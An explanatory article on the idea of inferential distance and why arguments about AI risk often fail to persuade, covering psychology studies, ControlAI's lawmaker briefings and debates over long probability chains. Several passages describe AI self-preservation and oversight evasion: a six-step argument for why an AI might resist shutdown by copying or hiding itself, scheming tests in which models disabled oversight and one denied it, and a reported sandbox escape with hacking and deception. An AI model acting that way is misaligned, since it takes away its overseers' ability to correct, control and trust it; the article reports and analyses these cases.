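# Inferential distance and why AI risk arguments often fail to persuade

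## The 2007 essay and the error it describes

Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and a speaker's claim. Each step is a concept or inference that the listener must accept before the next part of the argument makes sense. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, a short blog essay of 22 October 2007. He argued that people on both sides of a conversation habitually underestimate this distance. The speaker leaves out steps that the listener needs, and the listener, unaware that anything is missing, concludes that the speaker is foolish or arrogant. Yudkowsky and others soon applied the idea to arguments about the dangers of advanced AI.

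Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, worked in 2007 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he had helped to found in 2000. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) described reasoning errors that might lead people to misjudge threats to human survival. In late 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began to write about such errors on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for long stretches, and readers came to call his essays the Sequences. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Sequences moved there. The people who gathered around the two sites call themselves rationalists, and the Sequences are their shared reading. In 2011 members were rereading them together, one post a day. The thread for this essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, summarized it as a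 complaint that people explain the last step of an argument and skip the steps that lead to it from the listener's premises.

The LessWrong wiki defines inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts a person needs to share before they can get their point across. Richard Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, describes beliefs as a network in which each belief depends on others. In his deliberately silly example, one person says that apples grow on trees, and the other asks what trees are. The speaker had assumed a distance of one step, but it was two, because the listener needs the concept of a tree before they can understand the claim about apples.

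### The argument from the small band

Yudkowsky starts with hunter-gatherers, who on his account lived for most of human evolution in bands of at most 200, had no writing, and passed on everything they knew by speech and memory. In such a band, everyone shared all knowledge except private facts. Someone who found a new oasis only had to tell the others where it was, because they already knew what an oasis is, why water is good to drink, and how to walk there. A speaker might occasionally have had to explain one new concept, but almost never two at once, and nobody held a conclusion that rested on a hundred earlier results in books the others had not read.

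In that setting, everyone shares the same background, so no hidden body of knowledge could justify a claim that has no visible support. The listener concludes that the speaker must be, in Yudkowsky's words, "a liar or an idiot", and that a speaker who gets indignant at the disbelief must be crazy. The speaker, in turn, concludes that anyone who fails to see something blatantly obvious is stupid or deliberately obstinate. Yudkowsky claims that people still reason this way, even though years of specialised reading may now separate two people at the same table.

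Yudkowsky predicts that the speaker and the listener will make different mistakes. When an explanation fails, the speaker goes back one step and tries again, although the missing piece lies two or more steps back. If the listener still refuses to accept the claim, the speaker feels that he has explained enough and blames the listener's stupidity. The listener expects to see the truth of any sound claim in one step, and if he can't, he thinks the speaker is mad or conceited.

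The essay's worked example is a biologist who defends evolution by saying it is the simplest explanation. A physicist would take this argument seriously, so the biologist has only one step to cover. Physicists learn a history, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories had great success, and their training teaches them to respect Occam's razor (the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts).

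Someone without that training hears the same sentence as mildly interesting. Simplicity has never helped them make sense of office politics or fix a car, so they see no reason it should settle where species came from. They may also need more facts about fossils, but first they need a reason to give simplicity any weight, and the biologist, who stopped noticing that reason years ago, does not supply it. According to the LessWrong wiki, the listener also lacks an understanding of what counts as evidence and why some kinds are better than others. The biologist ends up thinking nonscientists are idiots, and the listener thinks the biologist is infatuated with a pet theory.

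One early commenter on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* objected to the example, pointing out that a creationist may understand the appeal to simplicity and answer that "God did it" is simpler still. Others replied that an all-powerful designer is a very complicated thing to assume. They may be right, but the creationist already holds a belief that competes with the biologist's, and filling in missing steps will not remove it. The essay does not discuss this problem. Counting steps does not distinguish such a listener from one who only lacks the background. Acton makes the same distinction with his apple tree. Telling a person about trees for the first time is fairly easy, but it is often much harder with someone who insists that there are no trees and that the thing with apples on it is an unusually large fern.

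### The advice

Yudkowsky mainly recommends starting from what the audience already knows or accepts and laying out the argument step by step from there. He writes that if you do not go back far enough, you are "just talking to yourself".

He also warns speakers not to give an argument more weight than the audience yet has reason to give it. Yudkowsky thinks that simplicity is a decisive argument for evolution, but a biologist who treats it as decisive still looks like a fanatic to people who do not yet see why it is. Speakers therefore have to explain why a form of argument deserves trust before they use it.

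Yudkowsky's last piece of advice is to give no hint that the audience is a dozen steps behind, because people who have never heard of inferential distance will hear only condescension. A speaker who follows this advice cannot explain why the conversation is going badly. A Mormon commenter on the essay described the same problem. Strangers often ask Mormons whether they expect to get their own planet after death. The commenter saw at least three large mistakes and a little truth in the question, but could not reply that the distance was too great and propose starting with the Plan of Salvation, since that would sound like an attempt at conversion. The example also shows that a speaker can be many steps from an audience whether or not the speaker's conclusion is true. Some readers later saw Yudkowsky's idea as an excuse for weak arguments.

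### Tappers, speakers and listeners

Yudkowsky combined his evolutionary explanation with two tendencies that psychologists had already studied. One is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others understand what they mean. The other is self-anchoring, in which people model other minds as slightly altered versions of their own. Both are closely related to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something one knows.

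The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is a study that Elizabeth Newton ran in 1990 as a graduate student in psychology at Stanford. She assigned participants to be tappers or listeners. Tappers picked familiar songs, such as "Happy Birthday", tapped out the rhythm, and predicted how often a listener would name the tune. They predicted success about half the time. Listeners named 3 songs out of 120, or 2.5 percent, according to the University of Arizona's account of the study. Tappers can't hear the taps without also hearing the melody in their heads, while listeners hear only disconnected knocks.

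Newton never published the study in a journal, but the physicist Carl Wieman (2007), who used it to explain why well-meant physics teaching so often fails, called it easily replicated and put the typical overestimate at a factor of 20. People make a similar error with speech. Those who hear a word clearly and then hear a muffled recording of it expect more than half of their peers to recognise the muffled version without help, when about a fifth can. Warning people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. When the recordings are less muffled, the estimates rise and are still too high, so "about half" is not just a guess people make when they have no idea.

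Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested something closer to ordinary conversation. They gave speakers sentences with two readings, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and a picture showing which reading to convey, in this case a man on foot running after a woman who was cycling. The speaker said the sentence to an addressee, trying to convey that meaning, and then judged whether the addressee had understood. Yudkowsky reported the figures in a companion essay, *Illusion of Transparency*. Speakers thought they had been understood in 72 percent of cases, but they had been understood in 61 percent. Guessing between two readings would already give about 50 percent, so their delivery added little. Speakers were also more prone to overestimate their success than to underestimate it, since they thought they had been understood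 in 46 percent of the cases where the addressee had misunderstood, but doubted it in only 12 percent of the cases where the addressee had understood.

Keysar and Henly also had people who knew the intended meaning listen in. These overhearers expected addressees to understand in 56 percent of cases, slightly below the true rate. This fits badly with the curse of knowledge, because if knowing the meaning were enough to make a sentence sound clear, the overhearers should have overestimated too. Keysar attributed the speakers' overestimate to an illusion of control, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle. People who choose their own lottery numbers feel that their chances have improved, and speakers similarly feel that their intonation conveys more than it does, even after a warning. Speakers overestimated less often when the ambiguity lay in a single word than when it lay in the grammar.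 Henly thought this was because speakers realise that no tone of voice can pick out one sense of a word.

Knowledge alone does produce the error in other experiments, though. *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment in which Keysar told subjects about a man who eats at a restaurant that a friend recommended and then leaves her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the subjects who knew that the meal had been bad, 59 percent thought that the friend would hear sarcasm, compared with 3 percent of those who knew that it had been good, even though the message was the same. In another experiment, Keysar and Bridget Bly taught one group that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means that the future looks good and taught another group that it means the future looks gloomy. After only a few minutes' acquaintance with the phrase, each group expected an uninformed listener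 to arrive at the meaning it had just learned.

Yudkowsky describes a listener who notices a gap and blames the speaker, but listeners can also think they understand when they don't. One early commenter on his essay recalled a biochemistry lecture that seemed to make sense until questions at the end revealed that the commenter had understood only the words "homology" and "prediction" and had filled in the rest with whatever seemed logical. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports a measured case of the same error. Native Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, a closely related language, more than their understanding of Spanish, and their greater confidence accounted for the difference. Savitsky and colleagues (2011) raise a similar possibility about friends, who may overestimate how much of their perspective they share. If closeness makes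 people overestimate understanding, the worst misjudgments may occur with audiences that seem close, such as scientists from the next department, rather than with obviously remote ones.

These studies are good evidence that speakers overestimate how well others understand them. They are weaker evidence about inferential distance, because hardly any of the tasks involves a chain of missing concepts. Newton's listeners knew "Happy Birthday", and Keysar and Henly's addressees knew what a bicycle was. The one thing they didn't know was which song or which reading the speaker had in mind. People who misjudge a gap this small will probably do worse with a gap of ten steps. Wieman relies on that extrapolation when he uses the tapping study to explain physics classes, but the study did not test it.

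### Doubts about the evolutionary story

The experiments provide even less evidence about life in hunter-gatherer bands. Modern students would overrate their own clarity in the same way whether the habit evolved in small groups or reflects how hard it is to set aside what one knows. The practical advice holds in either case, but the evolutionary account needs its own evidence, and Yudkowsky cites no anthropology for it.

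A commenter on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* questioned Yudkowsky's account of ancestral life. The commenter noted that shamans in some isolated societies today train for several years, and argued that they surely can't explain everything they learn in terms everyone follows and must sometimes tell people to eat a herb without saying why. The commenter also asked how much of the account was Yudkowsky's guess, how much was the consensus view, and where the papers were. The shaman example was offhand, but the difficulty it raises is real. If ancestral bands had such specialists, their members regularly met people who knew things they did not, and a reflex to treat every unsupported claim as a lie would have led them to refuse the medicine.

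Another early commenter thought the ancestral explanation likely but added one that doesn't depend on prehistory. Listeners who cannot follow the steps cannot tell a true claim from humbug, so it is reasonable for them to reject both as a policy. The same commenter observed that people do not reject both. Scientists and frauds have both made headway with the public, and societies have always had niches for people who claim esoteric knowledge. This is a harder problem for Yudkowsky's explanation than the shamans are, since it means that people sometimes listen to a claim many steps away because of who makes it.

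The thread also shows how easy it is to invent such stories. One reader suggested that evolution made children credulous because they have much to learn, and made adults resistant because they hold the group's knowledge. Another called this a just-so story, asked for a testable version, and offered the reverse, that children cannot risk wasting their formative years on false beliefs, while adults who have already reproduced can be as gullible as they like. A third reader found the reversed story obviously false. Yudkowsky's account can be reversed in the same way, since someone who alone knew where the water was had good reason to keep careful track of what the others did not know.

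## How the idea has been applied to AI risk, 2008 to 2026

Yudkowsky was already thinking about AI when he wrote about hunter-gatherers. In another post of October 2007, he described a chat room conversation from December 2002. He had been telling people that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. One listener was so taken with this that he went around calling Bayes "the secret of the universe", yet he could not follow the argument about words. Yudkowsky explained the prerequisites, but the man did not understand those either. Even at the most basic step, he could not work out how likely a yellow fruit is to be a banana.

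Yudkowsky concluded that he had wrongly assumed his words conveyed his meaning, and that when the listener repeated them in a slightly different order, he had mistaken this for proof of understanding. He also thought nobody had taken up his ideas about AI because they depended on earlier ideas about reasoning. He decided to explain those first, starting with an introduction to Bayes's theorem.

Yudkowsky had much groundwork to lay before he could discuss AI. On 31 May 2008 he published *A Premature Word on AI*, whose title suggests that he was writing before that groundwork was in place. According to the LessWrong thread *[SEQ RERUN] A Premature Word on AI*, he was responding to Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Roger Schank and others, and argued that a friendly general AI, meaning a broadly capable system that is safe for people, is not an insurmountable problem.

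### Six steps to an AI that resists being switched off

One claim that needs a lot of groundwork is that an advanced AI might resist being switched off. Suppose a shipping company lets a future AI system run its fleet, with instructions to keep costs down. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. They train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, until its outputs score well. They cannot yet read those numbers to find out why it behaves as it does.
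2. Developers increasingly train such systems as agents. An agent has an outcome to bring about and chooses actions that it expects to lead there, often over many steps and without asking a person about each one.
3. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. The fleet system might end up pursuing low recorded costs, for example, when the company wanted low costs.
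4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. The system cannot lower costs, recorded or real, after someone has switched it off.
5. A capable enough system can work this out, and can also find ways to act on it, such as copying itself to another computer or hiding what it is doing.
6. The system may know that people want to be able to switch it off and still give that wish no weight. Unless its developers have managed to make it care, it has a reason to resist and no stronger reason to comply.

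The fourth step is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008. An agent that designs medicines and an agent that plays chess have different goals, but both are more likely to achieve them if they stay switched on, even if neither fears death. Both can also usually use more money and computing power.

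People often reply to the sixth step that a really intelligent system would understand what its makers meant. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for leaving surviving offspring. People can understand this, but very few plan their lives around having as many children as possible.

Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software stops following the argument at step 1. They assume that a program does what a programmer told it to do, so one that resists shutdown either has a bug or was written to resist, and either way the remedy is to edit the code. When they ask why a program would care whether it is on, the speaker will probably reply with step 4, instrumental convergence, since that seems to answer the question. But the listener still lacks the idea that nobody wrote the behaviour, so they take the reply to mean that ordinary software wants to survive.

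This gap seems to be common. Leticia García Martínez briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she recalls that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive their users or resist shutdown. Her earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), reported that some people assume a system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme. She replies that a system can infer that the strategy its developer intended is not the best one for its own long-term goals. Her reply is correct as far as it goes, but it packs steps 2 to 5 into one sentence, and a listener who is still at step 1 will wonder where the long-term goals came from.

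Other people know the steps and reject one of them. In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had worked in high-frequency trading said that the industry already ran some of the most autonomous AIs in use, but allowed them only a narrow range of actions. The commenter expected similar limits to provide a lot of safety elsewhere. Another participant replied that trading was probably a special case, and that nobody could specify the limits well for more complicated work, such as management. The commenter understood the concepts but disagreed with the other participant about whether people can stop a system from acting on step 5.

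### Listeners who get stuck in different places

One parliamentarian whom García Martínez met objected instead that a company's board would stop it from building a system with unacceptable risks. The parliamentarian could accept all six steps above and still see no danger, because those steps don't cover how companies behave.

Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) will kill everyone. He writes that people have different ideas about why humanity would survive AGI, and each wants a different "obviously key" point addressed first. Some get loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. He had found no good solution, so he published what he called a poorly organized list of individual rants. He also assumed readers already knew about instrumental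 convergence, which made the list inaccessible to anyone who thinks of AI as ordinary software.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's remark that anyone who writes an overview of the subject has to make tradeoffs based on what they think matters most. Yudkowsky said he had tried to some extent to pick the more central difficulties, though he thought many people could also benefit from a list of a hundred less central ones. The commenter pointed out that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central. A year later Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the former Singularity Institute), wrote a list of ten basic points because, he explained, *AGI Ruin* was fairly long and gave more space to open technical problems than to the basics.

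The 2007 essay describes one speaker taking one listener through a single series of steps, and its advice is to start from what the audience already accepts. A writer with thousands of readers can't do that for all of them at once, but a speaker in a room can at least ask people what they believe. García Martínez recommends asking whenever someone says "That won't happen", because the belief behind the remark often stays hidden until it blocks the conversation.

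### Why machine learning researchers did not discuss it

In 2022 Bensinger wrote a post to explain why, in his view, many very smart people in machine learning were still discussing AGI at the level of about 1995. Machine learning researchers ought to have been easy to persuade, since step 1 is their daily work.

The post grew out of an argument on Twitter about whether the companies trying to build AGI were knowingly endangering the world. Michael Page replied that they mostly did not know, because nobody had laid out the case for the risks very clearly. When asked, he said that people at OpenAI did not discuss the subject widely, although its founders had started it partly out of concern about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that better arguments would help much, because it is hard to convince people that their own job does harm.

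Bensinger disagreed with both of them. He pointed out that a great many introductions already existed, in every style and for every audience, and that researchers could talk far more about AGI without coming close to quitting. He thought the main problem was fear of sounding strange. Researchers who came to take the risk seriously seldom told colleagues, who might hear it as an attack on the field. Bensinger also saw some inferential distance, since most scientists are not used to long-range forecasting or to holding back research because of its effects decades later. They work by established customs and do not normally change course because of an argument.

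Bensinger's remedy was for people to say exactly what they thought about AGI until it became normal to do so. His example was 2014, when, in his judgement, a sober article by Stephen Hawking had almost no effect, while Elon Musk's remark that AI was "summoning the demon" had a huge one. A commenter replied that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, a university press book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the influence may really have come from the book's long, careful explanation. Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important.

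Another commenter had worked at a large technology company's AI lab and had tried to raise large-scale risks with colleagues, for instance over lunch. The subject was distracting because AGI safety is a deep question that could easily draw people away from their work, rude because it implied that work they cared about was harmful, and low in status because it marked the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people", whose politics the colleagues disliked. The commenter concluded that most engineers learn which moral problems are theirs from social approval and disapproval, and that convincing arguments therefore do little. As evidence, the commenter cited an open letter condemning a man who had trained a language model on hateful forum posts and deployed it on the same forum. Prominent researchers had signed the letter within a day.

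If inferential distance holds researchers back, a patient explanation should change a researcher's mind even when their colleagues remain unconvinced. The social account predicts instead that researchers will change their minds when respected colleagues do, whether or not anyone has explained the argument to them. The lunchtime stories fit the social account better, although they come from one person's memory of one lab. They also suggest how the two problems could make each other worse, since nobody can start an explanation that takes hours if raising the subject is a faux pas.

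### A book for the public

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025, tries to lay out the whole argument for readers new to it. Its early chapters follow much the same order as the six steps, explaining that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, then how a trained system could come to want things, and why it would not want what its developers intended. Most chapters open with a parable that introduces an idea in a familiar setting. For readers who get stuck elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares answer further questions and objections online, chapter by chapter. This partly solves the problem that Yudkowsky could not solve in *AGI Ruin*, since the main text can keep to one order while readers look up their own objections.

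Clara Collier, who knew the authors' earlier writing, reviewed the book in *Asterisk Magazine* and found it more accessible, more up to date and "marginally less condescending" than that work, but also significantly less coherent. Many of its examples did not quite make sense to her, and she thought the authors did not fully explain some of their premises. The unexplained premises matter most here, because the book was meant to supply every step. A reader new to the subject might not notice the omission, like the biochemistry student who filled the gaps in a lecture with whatever seemed logical.

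### Briefing parliamentarians

ControlAI has applied the 2007 essay's advice in face-to-face meetings, and García Martínez quotes the essay as guidance in her 2025 post. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. About four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good.

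García Martínez therefore replaces jargon with plain explanations, and does not mention scheming until she has explained how AI systems work. She shortens step 1 to a line lawmakers can remember and repeat, "AI is grown, not built". She says lawmakers need such lines because they will have to explain to constituents and colleagues why they support the campaign.

But García Martínez opens the briefings with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, rather than with step 1. She found that if she began by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the reply would be "How so?", and she would have to make the whole case on her own authority as a policy adviser. She hands over the list of signatories and points out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.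 Some parliamentarians remark that even Bill Gates signed it. She then explains why these people are worried.

A lawmaker who trusts the experts she names can skip some of the steps. This is legitimate, because most people accept most of science on the word of experts, and a busy legislator has little choice. She also argues that AI companies should have to meet a standard similar to those for engineers, who have to show that a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it, and drug companies, which have to test a medicine before they sell it. This argument also avoids most of the chain. To accept it, a lawmaker needs to believe that AI is comparably dangerous, but does not need to know what instrumental convergence is.

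Staffers and MPs who saw ControlAI's own statement early on said that nobody would sign something containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported it. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. According to lgonza (2026), who assessed the campaign with a co-author, the count reached 125 on 5 May 2026, with 93 supporters at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Both assessors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

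García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it. It is good evidence that the lawmaker is willing to be associated with the issue, but much weaker evidence that they understand it. The statement cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A lawmaker can agree to all of that because they trust the experts or want regulation for other reasons.

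The way support grew also suggests that trust mattered. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, each new one took less effort, because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. The commenter from the AI lab would have predicted this. By lgonza's estimate, another five to ten parliamentarians signed because of constituents' emails, without any briefing.

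Some supporters have done more than sign. They have raised superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed a power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. People who do this have probably learned more of the argument than signing requires. But the listener in Yudkowsky's chat room also campaigned for Bayes, and only a question about bananas revealed what he had missed. Neither García Martínez nor lgonza reports asking supporters to explain in their own words why an AI might resist being switched off.

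### Steps that events have made visible

In 2008, Yudkowsky had to argue every step in the abstract, but speakers can now point to experiments. García Martínez recommends explaining loss of control with *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* (2024), by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave AI models a goal and let them discover in their working files that an oversight mechanism would interfere with it. Some models switched the mechanism off. When the researchers questioned OpenAI's o1 afterwards, it often kept denying what it had done.

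A speaker can now point to such cases when a listener doubts that software could work against its makers' oversight unless someone had programmed it to. The cases support step 1 and much of step 5, but they give less support to the steps about goals. A model that disables oversight to reach its goal is doing roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, but the researchers had mostly supplied that goal in the prompt. The tests are therefore little help with step 3, where a system acquires a goal that its developers did not intend.

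The research firm Engagious happened to test whether a real incident makes a warning more convincing. In July and August 2026 it played messages about AI risk to focus groups of American conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first-round message relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. In the second round, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it,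 many were horrified, and catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

The comparison is loose because the researchers also rewrote other parts of the message between rounds, including an open acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and the summary gives no scores. Even so, the result shows a limit to ControlAI's opening. A list of names persuades only people who trust those named, and American conservatives did not trust the heads of AI companies on this subject. Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for regulation is a poor test of understanding in focus groups, as it is in Parliament.

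After hearing about the incident, participants also brought up films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Engagious suggests that the script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted this. The films gave people a ready-made explanation for what the model had done, which in *The Terminator* is that a machine sets out to destroy humanity. A listener who fills in the missing steps that way accepts the danger but believes that an AI has to be evil before it will scheme, which is the misconception García Martínez tries to clear up in her briefings.

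## The objection that it excuses weak arguments

Any speaker who fails to convince an audience can say that the audience was too many steps away, whether or not the argument is sound. A listener who has not yet heard the steps can't tell if it is.

### Refusing claims one cannot check

The early commenter on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* who warned about humbug was defending that listener. Someone who rejects every claim whose steps they can't see will miss some truths but also reject many frauds. Yudkowsky treats this refusal as a habit left over from life in small bands, but on the commenter's account it would make just as much sense in a city full of strangers with something to sell.

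Several people in the same thread said inferential distance made their own beliefs hard to convey. Someone asked the Mormon commenter whether God commands things because they are good or they are good because God commands them. The commenter called this a matter of "large inferential distances" before explaining that moral laws bind God, who nevertheless gives different commands to different peoples. Another commenter suggested that the next breakthrough in physics may need several new ideas at once. Nobody could test these ideas separately, just as nobody can test a stone arch by placing its upper stones one at a time, and physicists would dismiss as a crackpot anyone who proposed them together. That may be true of some future theory, but anyone with a bad theory can make the same complaint.

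In 2015 a reader who returned to the essay concluded that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even sounds ridiculous, the cause is much more likely to be inferential distance than a flaw in the argument. This rule helps only when listeners have an independent reason to trust the expert. They have one in a physics lecture, because working technology already shows that physicists know what they are talking about. But a patient who applied the rule to a homeopath would blame every gap in the explanation on their own ignorance. With forecasts about advanced AI, people disagree about whether there is an independent reason to trust the experts.

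MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts part of the humbug objection, granting that an idea's crankish appearance counts against it, but says that appearances hardly matter once one has heard the arguments. One odd-looking person may have no good reason to expect UFOs to land in Greenland, while another has good reasons to expect AGI within a century, and the way to find out is to examine their reasons. That works for listeners with the time and background to judge those reasons. The humbug objection is about listeners who have neither, and appearances may be most of the evidence they have.

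The best reply comes from the 2007 essay, which makes the speaker responsible for supplying the missing steps. A speaker who blames inferential distance and stops there has ignored the essay's advice and admitted that the listener is still owed an explanation. The excuse does more harm when people who already agree use it among themselves to explain why outsiders don't, because no outsider is there to ask for the missing steps. A later commenter on the essay warned that people who believe they are many steps ahead of everyone else may stop seeking outside advice or look for a niche of like-minded people, and that those who stop seeking advice need good ways to avoid going crazy.

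### How quickly a long chain weakens

Even a speaker who supplies every step may have got one wrong. If an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95 percent likely to hold, the probability that they all hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A listener could therefore find every step convincing and still have good reason to think that the argument fails somewhere.

In 2012 a commenter on the essay made this point and also claimed that the usable length of a chain grows only with the logarithm of the reliability of the reasoning, so even much more reliable informal arguments could not be much longer. The commenter concluded that long chains require formal methods, such as mathematical proof.

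The commenter's mathematics is wrong. A chain of n steps, each correct with probability p, stays above even odds as long as pⁿ is greater than one half, which means that n must be smaller than ln 0.5 / ln p. This limit grows without bound as p approaches 1. When errors are rare, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the chance of an error at each step, so people who make a tenth as many mistakes can reason about ten times as far. A chain with p = 0.95 stays above even odds for 13 steps, and one with p = 0.995 does so for 138.

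The commenter was more convincing about why p is often lower than it looks. Informal arguments tend to rely on "I can't imagine an alternative" at several steps, and they can easily contain unstated assumptions, all of which have to be true. The argument that an AI would resist being switched off has only six steps, so the quality of each step matters more than the number of steps. If each step were 95 percent likely and independent of the rest, the probability that all six hold would be 74 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 26 percent.

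Counting steps also mixes concepts that a listener has to learn with premises that may be false, and only the probabilities of the premises should be multiplied. According to the LessWrong wiki, a short conversation would probably not be enough to explain evolution to someone without a science background. That does not make evolution more doubtful, because learning what counts as evidence does not add a claim that might be false.

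The AI argument uses the concept of an agent and the premise that training could leave a capable agent with a goal its developers did not intend. Someone who has never heard of agents needs an explanation, but someone who understands the concept and doubts the premise needs evidence.

### One chain or several routes

Yudkowsky calls careless multiplication of this kind the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, assumed even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. *The multiple stage fallacy* objects that each probability has to be conditional on Trump having cleared the earlier hurdles, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. People find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for victories they have only imagined, and they hesitate to give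 any single stage 80 or 90 percent for fear of overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that a forecaster who never gives a stage odds that high can make anything look almost impossible by listing more stages.

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by splitting it into six conditions. He gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones held, which multiply to about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares praised the report's reasoning but thought the figure was much too low. He puts the risk above 90 percent within our lifetimes. To reach 90 percent by Carlsmith's method, the six conditions would need probabilities of about 98 percent each.

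Soares (2022) prefers a different method in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, describing ruin as filling most of the space of possible outcomes, with survival as a narrow path through it. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several things is enough to cause the result. Several arguments can together make a conclusion likely even when each is a weak chain of reasoning. If three independent arguments each have a 36 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 percent.

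But if any one of several failures is enough for disaster, survival requires avoiding all of them. Soares is therefore also multiplying probabilities, in his case for the conditions of survival, and anyone who lists enough conditions can make survival look almost impossible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the same error. Few people can tell a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent one by intuition, yet ten independent routes to disaster give a total risk of 65 percent if each has a 10 percent chance, and only 18 percent if each has a 2 percent chance.

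The routes also have to be separate. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger says that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans for any of several reasons, such as its speed or mathematical ability, each of which would be enough by itself. This makes one step of the argument more secure, but every route still needs the step about unintended goals. If all the routes share a premise that has a 50 percent chance of being true, adding more routes cannot raise the probability of the conclusion above 50 percent.

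*AI doom is not only disjunctive* suggests that people discuss the particular probabilities instead of arguing about whether doom requires many steps or could happen by many routes. An event can have many conditions and still be likely. Ten conditions that are each 99 percent likely, for example, will all hold about nine times in ten. This seems right, and it returns the dispute to whether each premise is true, which people can't settle by counting steps or routes.

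### The cost of a reading list

Checking whether the premises are true can take a lot of reading. The blog Nintil suggests that this is why sceptics have written so little detailed criticism of AI risk, and compares it to homeopathy. Hardly anyone reads homeopathy journals before dismissing homeopathy, because it would be irrational to spend that much effort without some reason to expect a change of mind. Similarly, a sceptic who doubts that an AI could build advanced nanotechnology is unlikely to read a whole book on the subject just because a believer recommends it.

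*Set Sail For Fail?*, the Nintil essay that sets out this view, does not liken AI risk to homeopathy in other respects. It takes the risk seriously and calls every critique that completely rejects it flawed. Its remedy is to argue from as few premises as possible. It drops the self-replicating nanotechnology, explosive self-improvement and unlimited persuasion of well-known scenarios, and relies on speed, memory and planning, which people already associate with computers. However, its argument is shorter partly because it assumes the hardest step, which is explaining why an AI would be in conflict with humanity. The AI in its scenarios has the explicit goal of making Earth uninhabitable, so the essay explains only how an AI might win such a conflict.

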